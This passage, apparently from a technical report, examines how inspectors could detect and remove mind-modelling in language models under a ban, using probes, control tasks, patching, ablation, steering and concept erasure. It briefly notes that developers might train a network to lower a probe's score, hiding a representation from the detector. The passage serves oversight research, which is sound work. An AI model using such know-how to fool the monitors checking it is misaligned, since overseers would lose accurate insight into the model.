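Zhu and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a small network with a hidden layer of 256 units, and accuracy rose overall. They took this to mean that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form than a linear probe can read. Another possible explanation is that the probe inferred the beliefs itself. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the statement with the fact that Anna missed the move, so it could detect a belief even in a network that represented only physical facts.

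This error is serious for a ban because an inspector who confused the premises (*L*₀, *L*₁ and *S*) with the belief *B* would flag a permitted system as a violation, and might then suppress knowledge the system needs for its work. The difference between the premises and the belief also appears in practice. *OmniToM* describes research by Jung and others in which models could identify what a character perceived but struggled to infer the resulting belief.

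Linear probes make the same error when the stories are unbalanced. If the key always starts in the drawer and ends in the jar, Anna believes it is in the jar exactly when she sees the move (*S*). A probe trained to predict her belief can then rely on *S* alone. Swapping the two places in half of the stories removes that shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues found that the words with the most influence on the belief directions were those describing the protagonist's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the protagonist noticed that event. A direction that represented the protagonist's belief would depend on these words, but so would one that only responded to the story's premises.

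*CoSToM* (2026) uses a second copy of the language model as a far more powerful probe. The first copy processes a dialogue, and the researchers insert its activations from a chosen layer into the second, which then answers questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Correct answers show that the layer contains enough information to reconstruct those mental states. But the second copy can infer beliefs from evidence, so the layer may have contained only the evidence. The method is therefore useful for ruling layers out but poor at showing that a ban has been broken.

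### Controls for the probe's own contribution

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe does by itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worked on grammar, training probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control, they gave each word a random label that it kept throughout, so that "key" might always count as a verb. A network has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure as

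selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy, which is one reason linear probes remain the default.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure, pointing out that the best possible solver of a control task simply memorises each word's label and guesses the most common label for words it hasn't seen. Memorising labels isn't enough for real language tasks, because the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

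Another control is to train the same probe on a network with the same design but random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about people, but it still mixes its inputs in many arbitrary ways, and some of those mixtures may help the probe. Only the part of the score above this baseline can be due to what the network learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) combined the two controls and found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the network was untrained. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and subtracting it from the probe's score can underrate a network whose representations make words easy to tell apart.

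Neither control detects a surface cue that correlates with the real labels. If every true-belief story contains the word "calls", as the hair-dye story did, the real probe can succeed by detecting that word. Randomising the labels breaks the link between "calls" and true belief, so the control probe fails and the real probe's selectivity is high.

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether an intermediate state in a model's written reasoning leads to success. The suspected shortcut was the state's position in the chain, so the control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. A probe could then do well on the control only by learning how often states at each position lead to success. All 50 real probes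 beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the Anna example, the equivalent control would shuffle the belief labels only among stories that share a template and a final location.

Some probes don't require fitting. Their *w* is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applies such directions to data they weren't built from and compares them with two controls, randomised labels and randomly chosen directions. It scales each comparison by the spread of that control's results, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

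### Model size, fine-tuning and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the belief probes on 12 models in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, which expands on a 2024 workshop paper. The models were six versions of Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and six of Pythia, with 70 million to 12 billion. They used BigToM again but probed the residual stream at the last token.

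Probes predicted the oracle label accurately for every model. They reached 95% even on the smallest Pythia, and the information generally appeared in the first layers. Representing this label may not take much understanding, since comparing words could be enough. In the Noor story, the true statement is the one that matches the last description of the pitcher's contents.

Probes could detect the protagonist label only in the middle layers, and their accuracy depended heavily on the model. It reached about 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. Fine-tuning the models as assistants raised accuracy by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference to the 70-billion-parameter model. If this pattern holds in general, training a small model to be helpful also makes its representations of other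 people's beliefs clearer.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) found something similar in the answers of Olmo2 and Pythia models. The models performed above chance on false-belief tasks only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text, and only late in training. Later fine-tuning helped most with false beliefs that the story left unstated. Olmo2 13B also confused the characters. When it was asked about the character who always knew where the object was, its answers still depended on what the other character knew. In such a model, a probe for one character's belief might partly detect the other's.

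Bortoletto and colleagues controlled for the size of their probes, which had up to 16,385 parameters, in two ways. First, they trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. Second, they used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to their main directions of variation, and found that probes with far fewer parameters, often less than a tenth as many, kept most of the accuracy. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

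The controls don't support a conclusion that strong. A probe trained on shuffled labels will score at chance on stories outside the training set, whatever information it uses, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that applies to new stories. Shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the wording. The compression test does show that the information isn't spread over thousands of numbers, but a surface cue could be just as compact.

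The belief representations were also sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered the protagonist probes' accuracy, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Accuracy also generally fell when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although this was meant to help. Accuracy rose only when the story explicitly stated what the protagonist had believed at the start. The oracle probes' accuracy stayed at around 95% or higher throughout. A detector validated on tidy stories could therefore be much less accurate on ordinary text, even if nobody was trying to evade it.

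To steer the models, Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong completions and added it to the residual stream. This worked better than shifting individual attention heads. The largest improvement came when Llama-2-13B-chat had to infer beliefs from a character's actions. With steering, it answered both versions correctly in 87% of scenarios, up from 31%.

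### Video and newer language models

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that process video as well as text. They built 1,296 short scenes, each with two characters in a grid of three rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. They probed LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers to the last ones, distinguished correct from incorrect accounts of the protagonist's belief.

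This result looks stronger than that of Zhu and colleagues, who found only a small group of useful heads, but the task was different. Li and colleagues counted an example as correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right inference, so a probe could gain accuracy by detecting a mismatched perspective. They also had only 148 samples for training and validating the probes, a quarter of which were used for validation. With so few samples and so many heads, the best heads will score well partly by luck.

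Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, describe in more detail what a probe might be detecting. They studied Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, mostly using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each item contained two colours in random order, so that a model couldn't pass by copying the only colour or the last one. They swapped small parts of the activations between runs and found a "slot" that holds a value such as *blue*, and a separate "router", active where the question is asked, that selects between Anna's belief and reality.

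The slot has no label to show whether its content is a belief, so a probe that reads "drawer" from it may be reading Anna's belief in one story and a plain fact in another. The router, which sits at the question, is the better target for a ban. However, the stories in this research are still very simple, and only the companies that own the leading closed models can run the same experiments on them, because the experiments require access to the weights.

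### The model's picture of its user

In 2024, Chen and others built a dashboard to give users some insight into and control over a chatbot's picture of them. It used linear probes for the user's characteristics. According to Nguyen, the probes were nearly perfect on their original data, which language models had generated, and averaged 80% accuracy on real conversations. They became more accurate as a conversation went on.

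The drop isn't surprising, since Garg's text-only classifier showed how obvious generated users make their traits. For the same reason, the nearly perfect score may be weak evidence of what the model had inferred.

The 80% is harder to interpret because it could be too low or too high. If the labels are the users' real traits, a probe that correctly reads a wrong guess by the model will be marked wrong. A probe that picks up telltale vocabulary can also get the label right when the model has made no guess. The improvement over a conversation is ambiguous too, because more text could help the model guess better or give the probe more vocabulary to use. An inspector needs the model's own guesses as labels, as Holmov and colleagues argued, and a text-only baseline on the same real conversations.

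A probe for the user's false beliefs would fit the purpose of a ban much better than a probe for age or education, but it would be harder to build because real users' false beliefs aren't labelled.

### How many alarms would be right

Unlike these probes, a detector for a ban has to estimate whether the network is modelling a mind at all. Zhu and colleagues' probe estimates whether a given statement is true for Anna, and it produces a number even if the text is about the boiling point of water. Training the detector requires examples with and without such modelling, and using it requires a threshold on *p* above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more false alarms.

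Suppose a detector catches 95% of banned modelling and gives a false alarm on 2% of everything else. An inspector runs it on 10,000 prompts, of which 500, or 5%, involve banned modelling. The detector catches 475 of these and misses 25. It also gives false alarms on 190 of the other 9,500 prompts. Of the 665 alarms in total, 475 are correct, or about 71%.

In general, if π is the share of prompts with banned modelling, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

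share of alarms that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

With the same detector and 10,000 prompts, the share falls quickly as the banned behaviour gets rarer:

| Prompts with banned modelling | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 199.98 | 0.5% |

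If only one prompt in 1,000 involves banned modelling, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.04% for 71% of alarms to remain correct. A ban makes most sense for systems with narrow technical jobs, which should seldom have any reason to model people. At a 2% false-alarm rate, nearly all alarms on these systems would be false, and the people who check them may stop taking them seriously.

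The 95% and 2% are also generous. A detector as accurate as the best protagonist head in Mistral-7B might catch 78% of cases and give false alarms on 22% of the rest. At a base rate of 5%, it would produce 390 true alarms and 2,090 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct. Checking every token increases the risk of false alarms. If each token has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 100-token answer has an 87% chance of triggering at least one. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an inspector should still measure the false-alarm rate for whole conversations rather than single activations.

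### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that performs well under good controls shows that information is present. When a probe performs at chance, the information may still be there, and a different kind of probe, location or set of examples might reveal it. A chance result is especially easy to mistake for proof of absence after someone has tried to remove the ability, because successful removal would produce the same result.

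A probe may miss a belief representation because it is in a form the probe can't read. The gains from non-linear probes in Zhu and colleagues' experiments could come from beliefs that a linear probe misses, or from the probes computing the beliefs themselves. A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a representation but more likely to read only the premises, so an inspector who switches to one also needs stricter controls.

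A probe's result also depends on where in the text it is applied. Steele and colleagues found that the model retrieves the relevant value from the text when a question calls for it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. In Anna's story, the network might hold only the physical facts until somebody asks where Anna will look. A probe on the last word of the story would then find no belief, even though a probe on the last word of the question could find one.

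The training examples can also be too narrow. Steele and colleagues compared beliefs that a text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs that the model has to infer from what Anna saw. For each kind, the part of the activations that controlled the answers had eight dimensions, and the two parts shared roughly three. A detector trained only on stated beliefs might therefore miss some inferred ones, which matter more for deception.

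An inspector can reduce these risks by testing the probe on cases where the network clearly tracks a belief, in the same format as the cases where the probe found nothing. If the probe misses those beliefs, its negative results elsewhere are weak evidence that no belief is represented. After any attempt to remove a representation, the inspector should also train new probes on the altered network, at every layer and at several positions, since the old probe may have failed only because the representation moved. This is a particular risk if developers trained the network to lower the old probe's score.

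## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses, because later layers may not use everything earlier layers pass along. This is one reason *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing alone as research into how a network works. If an inspector deleted a readable but unused pattern, the probe would fail and the inspector might conclude that the ban was working, even though the model still predicted where Anna will look just as accurately.

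A model can also use information that probes barely detect, so probe accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that represent the objects (replacing their activations with ones from another run) changed the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

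*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. It ranked the features from one set of activations twice, by how closely they matched a probe and by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe relied on.

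### Patching and ablation in Anna's story

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the answer. An inspector could use it to test whether a particular attention head signals that Anna's belief is out of date.

1. Run the model on a source story in which the key starts in the jar and Anna watches Ben move it to the drawer. Save the head's output at the last token of the prompt.
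2. Run the model on a target story in which the key starts in the drawer and Ben moves it to the jar unseen. Record the model's scores for "drawer" and "jar".
3. Run the target story again with the saved output in place of the head's own. Let the later layers carry on as normal, and record the two scores again.

The right answer to "Where will Anna look?" is "drawer" in both stories, so a head that simply carried the word "drawer" would change nothing. A head that carried "Anna's belief is up to date" would push the model towards "jar", which is wrong in both stories. Sahin and colleagues used pairs like this and measured the push with a causal mediation score:

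*s* = (*f*(patched)[jar] − *f*(patched)[drawer]) − (*f*(target)[jar] − *f*(target)[drawer])

Here *f* gives a word's logit, the score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If the model gives "drawer" 9 and "jar" 6 without the patch, and 8 and 7.5 with it, then *s* = −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. The model still answers "drawer", but the patch multiplies the odds of "jar" against "drawer" by about 12 (e^2.5).

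Patching shows that a component influences the answer. It shows what information the component carries only through how the stories differ, which is why the swapped locations matter.

Ablation tests whether the model can do without a component. The inspector sets the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a different input, and counts how many more questions the model gets wrong. Zeroing is the crudest option, because it may give later layers values unlike any in training and so worsen the answers for reasons unrelated to beliefs. The inspector should therefore also ablate an equally large set of other components for comparison. Ablation can miss a head if another head does the same job.

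### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace the whole path from a story to an answer about a character's belief, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have known.

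The model processes the story before the question, so what it stores about the story cannot depend on which question follows. It retrieves the relevant information later through what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model stores the information, called the payload, with an address at one token and carries a matching pointer to a later token. An attention head then compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and copies the payload from the one that matches.

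The tickets consist of ordering IDs, which mark whether a character, container or drink came first or second in the story. In layers 20 to 34, the token for each character and container holds its own ID. By layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds the drink's ID and copies of the IDs of the character and container that go with it, which binds the three together. The final token receives the IDs of the character and container in the question. Matching these with the copies at the drink tokens retrieves a drink's ID, such as "second drink", which the final token holds in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses that ID to fetch the word "coffee".

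In one patching experiment, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with different drinks. The first story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its answer was "coffee". The answer to the second was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. Copying the final token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 test cases. Copying them from anywhere between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. In those layers, the final token's activations must have represented "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

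A third lookback brings in what a character can see, the equivalent of *S* in Anna's story. When the text includes a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model forms a visibility ID at that sentence. To find it, Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character could not see the other and patched in activations from stories in which that character could. A patch worked if it changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. In between, only patching both together worked, as expected if an address at the sentence had to match a pointer at the question. This lookback may retrieve the ordering ID of the character in view, but stories with only two characters can't show whether it does.

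In these stories, the containers' contents never change, so a character who misses something is ignorant, whereas Anna has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in the BigToM stories, which do include false beliefs. A whitelist that allowed knowledge but not belief would still have to allow most of the mechanism they describe. The binding step would be just as useful for a recipe or a list of who owns which car, and only the visibility lookback looks much like mind-modelling.

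### Shared heads for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues measured how much of the mechanism is specific to beliefs by patching all 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time, using their matched belief, photograph and code prompts. They repeated some of the experiments in Gemma-2-27B-it.

Two groups of heads stood out in Qwen's 48 layers. Those in layers 29 to 35 affected the answer according to whether a belief had diverged from reality, and those in layers 36 to 46 according to which answer was right. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads and retrieval heads. They listed the scores of all heads under one condition as a "fingerprint". The correlation between two fingerprints measures how far the two conditions rely on the same heads. The divergence and retrieval fingerprints for beliefs correlated at only 0.26, but their sum almost perfectly predicted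 the fingerprint for pairs of stories in which both the divergence and the right answer changed (*r* = 0.98). The model seems to detect the divergence first and then retrieve the answer, and the effects of the two steps roughly add. In Gemma, the figures were 0.25 and 0.99.

The fingerprints from different tasks were much more alike:

| Tasks compared in Qwen | Divergence fingerprints | Retrieval fingerprints |
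|---|---|---|
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The closest match in the divergence column is between stories about people's beliefs and short Python programs with no people in them. In Gemma, the divergence heads for beliefs and photographs also overlapped, but Sahin and colleagues didn't run the code patching there.

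The same heads might still do different things in each task, so Sahin and colleagues also steered them. They selected 22 heads by their effect on belief divergence and took the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date cases. They added these differences as steering directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. Directions from belief prompts moved the model towards the other location by 20.9 logits, those from photographs by 23.2 and those from code by 15.6. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to less than 1 logit either way.

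Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. As a share of the effect that each task's own directions had:

| Prompts | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The model may use some parts of the signal for only one task, which could explain some of the gaps. Each task's own directions also had an advantage because Sahin and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same prompts.

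The divergence signal works partly by changing where the retrieval heads attend. In false-belief stories, these heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. After the researchers subtracted a "false minus true belief" direction from the residual stream, the current location received more. Restoring the retrieval heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, undid about 21% of the shift in the model's answer scores on false-belief stories and 58% of the opposite shift on true-belief stories, so the signal must also reach the answer by other routes. Word position alone doesn't explain the signal's effect, because patching the divergence heads still shifted the scores in pairs of programs with the answer at the same position.

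The overlap complicates a ban on mind-modelling, because removing the divergence heads should also damage the model's ability to report what an old photograph shows or what a copied Python list contains. A system that writes software needs the second ability.

Sahin and colleagues patched and steered the heads but did not ablate them, so we don't know how much damage ablation would do. Their steering results suggest that removing the signal may be harder than adding it. Subtracting the direction from false-belief stories cut the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 13.5 logits, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as far as with a random direction (94.7%). Adding the direction to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random direction. Steering was better at making the model treat correct beliefs as outdated than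 at stopping it from treating outdated beliefs that way, and a ban would need to do the second.

Sahin and colleagues point out that their results don't exclude circuits that serve only beliefs. They found a shared mechanism and no separate one, but they tested only two models and three story templates, each with a single change and two possible answers. They didn't test intentions, desires or beliefs that change several times, and they leave open whether the models reason about minds at all. The shared mechanism contrasts with the human brain, where a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to the same content in an outdated photograph.

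Nested beliefs need separate experiments, and many existing questions about them depend on fewer events than their order suggests. If Ben and Anna watch the key's last move together, "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the key is?" depends on the same event as "Where is the key?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted the separate events each question depends on. Of the fourth-order questions in HI-ToM, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, only 2.5% depended on four events, and about three-quarters depended on one or two. On new questions that required a separate event for each level, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5% for first-order beliefs to 20.0% for fourth-order ones. The paper also reports interventions on models' activations, which traced a common type of error to evidence for a shallower belief. An ablation that sharply lowers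 a model's HI-ToM score might therefore have damaged only its representations of simpler beliefs.

### Zeroing the units that respond to mental states

Tsvilodub and colleagues removed parts of the network and measured the loss, in 20 models from four families. They found the parts with localisers, a method from brain imaging. A localiser is a set of stories that call for some ability and a set of similar stories that don't, and the researcher looks for the parts that respond differently to the two sets. One of their localisers contrasted false beliefs and desires with outdated photographs, physical descriptions and mechanical causes. Another used economic games and asked either what a player believed about an offer or how much money the player ended up with. The rest covered irony and deceit, intentional harm, and combinations of these materials.

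They treated each number in a layer's output as a unit and used a t-test to compare its activations on the two kinds of story. They selected the units with the clearest differences, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of the units that had responded least.

Averaged over models and localisers, zeroing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, with no clear loss on two tests of general language ability. But most of this loss also occurred when control units were zeroed instead. The regression coefficient for the loss on theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than for the control ablation. For pragmatics, it was 0.30, only 0.07 more than for the control. If these are changes in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model that scored 70% on theory of mind would drop to about 64.5%,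 compared with about 66% when the control units were zeroed. Only three of the eight localisers did more harm than their controls on both kinds of test, one of them marginally.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, where the model must report which object is in which box. For most localisers, including the three that did better than their controls, ablation harmed performance most on this task. The effect on analogies was generally smaller or less consistent. This evidence, from a different method and different models, also suggests that theory of mind shares mechanisms with keeping track of objects. One localiser even included stories about outdated photographs among its controls, which should have helped to screen out units that respond to both.

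### Sensitive weights and early layers

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered weights instead of activations. They used squared gradients to estimate how much the loss on false-belief stories would rise if each weight changed. They selected the most sensitive weights, at most 5 in every 100,000, and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary text. They then set the remaining weights to the average of the other weights in the same matrix. Thirteen of the 15 models lost between 6 and 23 points on a set of eight kinds of story, while making the same change to random weights had no effect.

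In only two of the eight kinds does the character hold a false belief. In the other six, the character is right, for instance because someone has told them what is in the bag. Averaging the two groups separately shows how much the effect differs between models:

| Model | Loss on false-belief stories | Loss on stories where the character is right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.0 points | 6.6 points |
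| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −2.3 (a gain) | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −19.3 (a gain) | 6.6 points |

Only the first row looks much like a loss of belief tracking. In the two Instruct models, the same procedure raised accuracy when the character's belief was false and lowered it when the belief was true. Wu and colleagues also tried many settings for each model and reported the one that did the most harm, so an inspector should expect smaller average losses than those reported.

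The weights they found are closely tied to rotary positional encoding, which many current models use to track word positions. After the change, models with this encoding became worse at repeating a passage, and most also scored lower on MMLU. The researchers found no damaging set of weights in Jamba, which lacks this encoding. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, said in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that the results suggest a model's internal "beliefs" grow out of the way it tracks where words are and how they relate. A simpler explanation may be enough, since a model that loses track of word order will also lose track of who was in the room when the key moved.

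*CoSToM* locates theory of mind in the first few layers, whereas Sahin and colleagues identified the middle and late layers. Its method is called causal tracing, but it uses a second copy of the model as a probe, and that copy can infer mental states by itself. In Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified one negotiator's desires with 40.8% accuracy from layer 2 and only 2.4% from layer 24, against a baseline of 39.8%. Early activations are still close to the words, so the second copy can draw on most of the dialogue to make its own inferences.

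The researchers then trained a small number of extra weights in the early layers to make the second copy's answers more accurate. The model's replies in negotiations improved, and human judges' ratings of the theory of mind in those replies rose from 0.165 to 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training early layers can evidently help a model use theory of mind. The researchers didn't remove anything to test whether the model's existing ability depends on those layers.

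### Evidence for separate social machinery

The best evidence that selective removal might be possible comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers. In a social example, someone either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to predict anger or gratitude.

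Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two problems by the gradient of the answer scores. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, replaced their activations with values from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks.

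| Source of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-2, an old model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

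Ablating the social neurons reduced performance four times as much on social tasks as on other tasks, but a loss of 7.9% leaves most of the ability in place. Each ablation used the neurons for a single task, so ablating a set drawn from many social tasks might remove more of the ability, though it might also do more damage to other abilities.

These results seem to conflict with the overlap that Sahin and colleagues found between beliefs and code, since Han and colleagues counted code as formal reasoning. But Han and colleagues looked at MLP neurons, while Sahin and colleagues looked at attention heads. Predicting that someone will be angry also doesn't require keeping an outdated record of where a key is. Both findings could be right if knowledge about people is stored largely in separate neurons, while tracking what people have missed uses attention heads that also process code. In that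 case, it would be easier to remove a model's knowledge of what makes people angry than its ability to predict where Anna will look.

### A selectivity test

To find out whether an ablation removes mind-modelling in particular, an inspector can compare the fall in accuracy on mental-state items (Δ_mind) with the fall on matched items that involve no mind (Δ_match). Some items are more fragile than others, so the inspector should subtract the same difference for a control ablation of equal size:

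selectivity = (Δ_mind − Δ_match) for the ablation − (Δ_mind − Δ_match) for the control

This selectivity describes an ablation, whereas Hewitt and Liang's describes a probe. Suppose that removing a set of heads lowers the score by 30 points on Anna's false belief and 22 on photographs and code, while removing random heads lowers it by 9 and 6. The selectivity is (30 − 22) − (9 − 6) = 5 points, so most of the 30-point loss isn't specific to minds. The first part of this formula would give 7.9 − 2.0 = 5.9 for the social neurons that Han and colleagues ablated, although they didn't match their tasks from other domains item by item with the social ones.

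The model should start with similar accuracy on both kinds of item, because if it is already guessing on one kind, its accuracy there can't fall much further. The inspector should also record the logits, since a 13.5-logit shift barely changed accuracy in the experiment by Sahin and colleagues.

The wrong answers matter as well. With two possible locations, a model that has lost the thread entirely will be right about half the time. A model that has lost only the ability to represent Anna's mistake should say "jar" every time, just as memo-junior does. The matched items from Anna's test set separate the possibilities:

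| Item | Intact model | Only belief tracking removed | Shared divergence signal removed | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Drawer | Jar | Jar | Guesses |
| True belief | Jar | Jar | Jar | Guesses |
| Outdated photograph | Drawer | Drawer | Jar | Guesses |
| Copied variable | Drawer | Drawer | Jar | Guesses |
| Aliased variable | Jar | Jar | Jar | Guesses |

Results on the two belief items are the same whether an intervention removes only the model's representation of beliefs or a signal that other tasks also use. Someone who tested only beliefs would therefore approve a model that could no longer work out what an old photograph shows or track a copied variable.

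## Erasing mental-state information from activations

Concept erasure edits a network's activations so that no probe can recover one chosen property from them, while changing as little else as possible. It aims to be more precise than ablating part of the network, which removes everything that part carries. Researchers developed it mainly for fairness, for instance to stop a system that screens job applications from using an applicant's gender. Under a mind-modelling ban, the erased property would be what Anna believes. The edit would run on every input and leave the weights unchanged.

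Nobody appears to have published an experiment that erases information about beliefs or other mental states in this way. Nearly all the tests concern labels such as gender, dialect and part of speech, so they are evidence about a ban only by analogy.

### One direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the direction of the probe's weights from every activation, just as Kim and colleagues deleted the refusal direction. It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than guessing. In one test on BERT, an older language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, 20 rounds aimed at parts of speech removed 360 of those dimensions, and probes could still beat the best constant guess.

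*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this waste arises. Suppose a property depends only on a number *s*, and *n* is unrelated noise. If the activation is (*s*, *n*), INLP deletes the first coordinate and stops. The activation (*s* + *n*, *n*) contains the same information, but the best probe has to subtract the second coordinate from the first. Deleting that probe's direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, *s* + 2*n*, which still correlates with *s*, so INLP has to delete a second direction, which also erases *n*. An inspector therefore can't conclude that a network spreads a belief over 40 dimensions because erasing it took 40 rounds.

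### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly how much a linear eraser has to remove. (The name stands for least-squares concept erasure.) They say that activations *X* linearly guard a property *C* if no linear probe predicts *C* better than a constant guess does:

min over *W*, *b* of E[ℓ(*WX* + *b*, *C*)] = min over *b* of E[ℓ(*b*, *C*)]

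Here E is the average over the data, *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, and ℓ is any loss that is convex in the probe's output, such as cross-entropy.

Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. An equivalent condition is that every number in the activation has zero covariance with the property:

Σ_XC = Cov(*X*, *C*) = 0

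The proof first assumes that all classes have the same average activation. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. That average prediction equals the probe's prediction at the class's average activation, which is the same for every class. A probe that always gives this one prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the class averages differ, a linear probe with a small weight along the difference achieves lower cross-entropy than any constant prediction.

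Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ *P* *W* (*x* − E[*X*])

In this formula, *W* is a whitening transformation, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* projects the whitened activations onto the directions that covary with the property, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation. For a property with *k* values, this removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions, so erasing 18 parts of speech removes 17 dimensions instead of 360. In the example above, LEACE turns (*s* + *n*, *n*) into (*n*, *n*), which removes *s* and keeps the noise in both places.

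Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender only at chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. The erasure makes the average activations for women's and men's biographies equal overall, but these averages can still differ within a profession.

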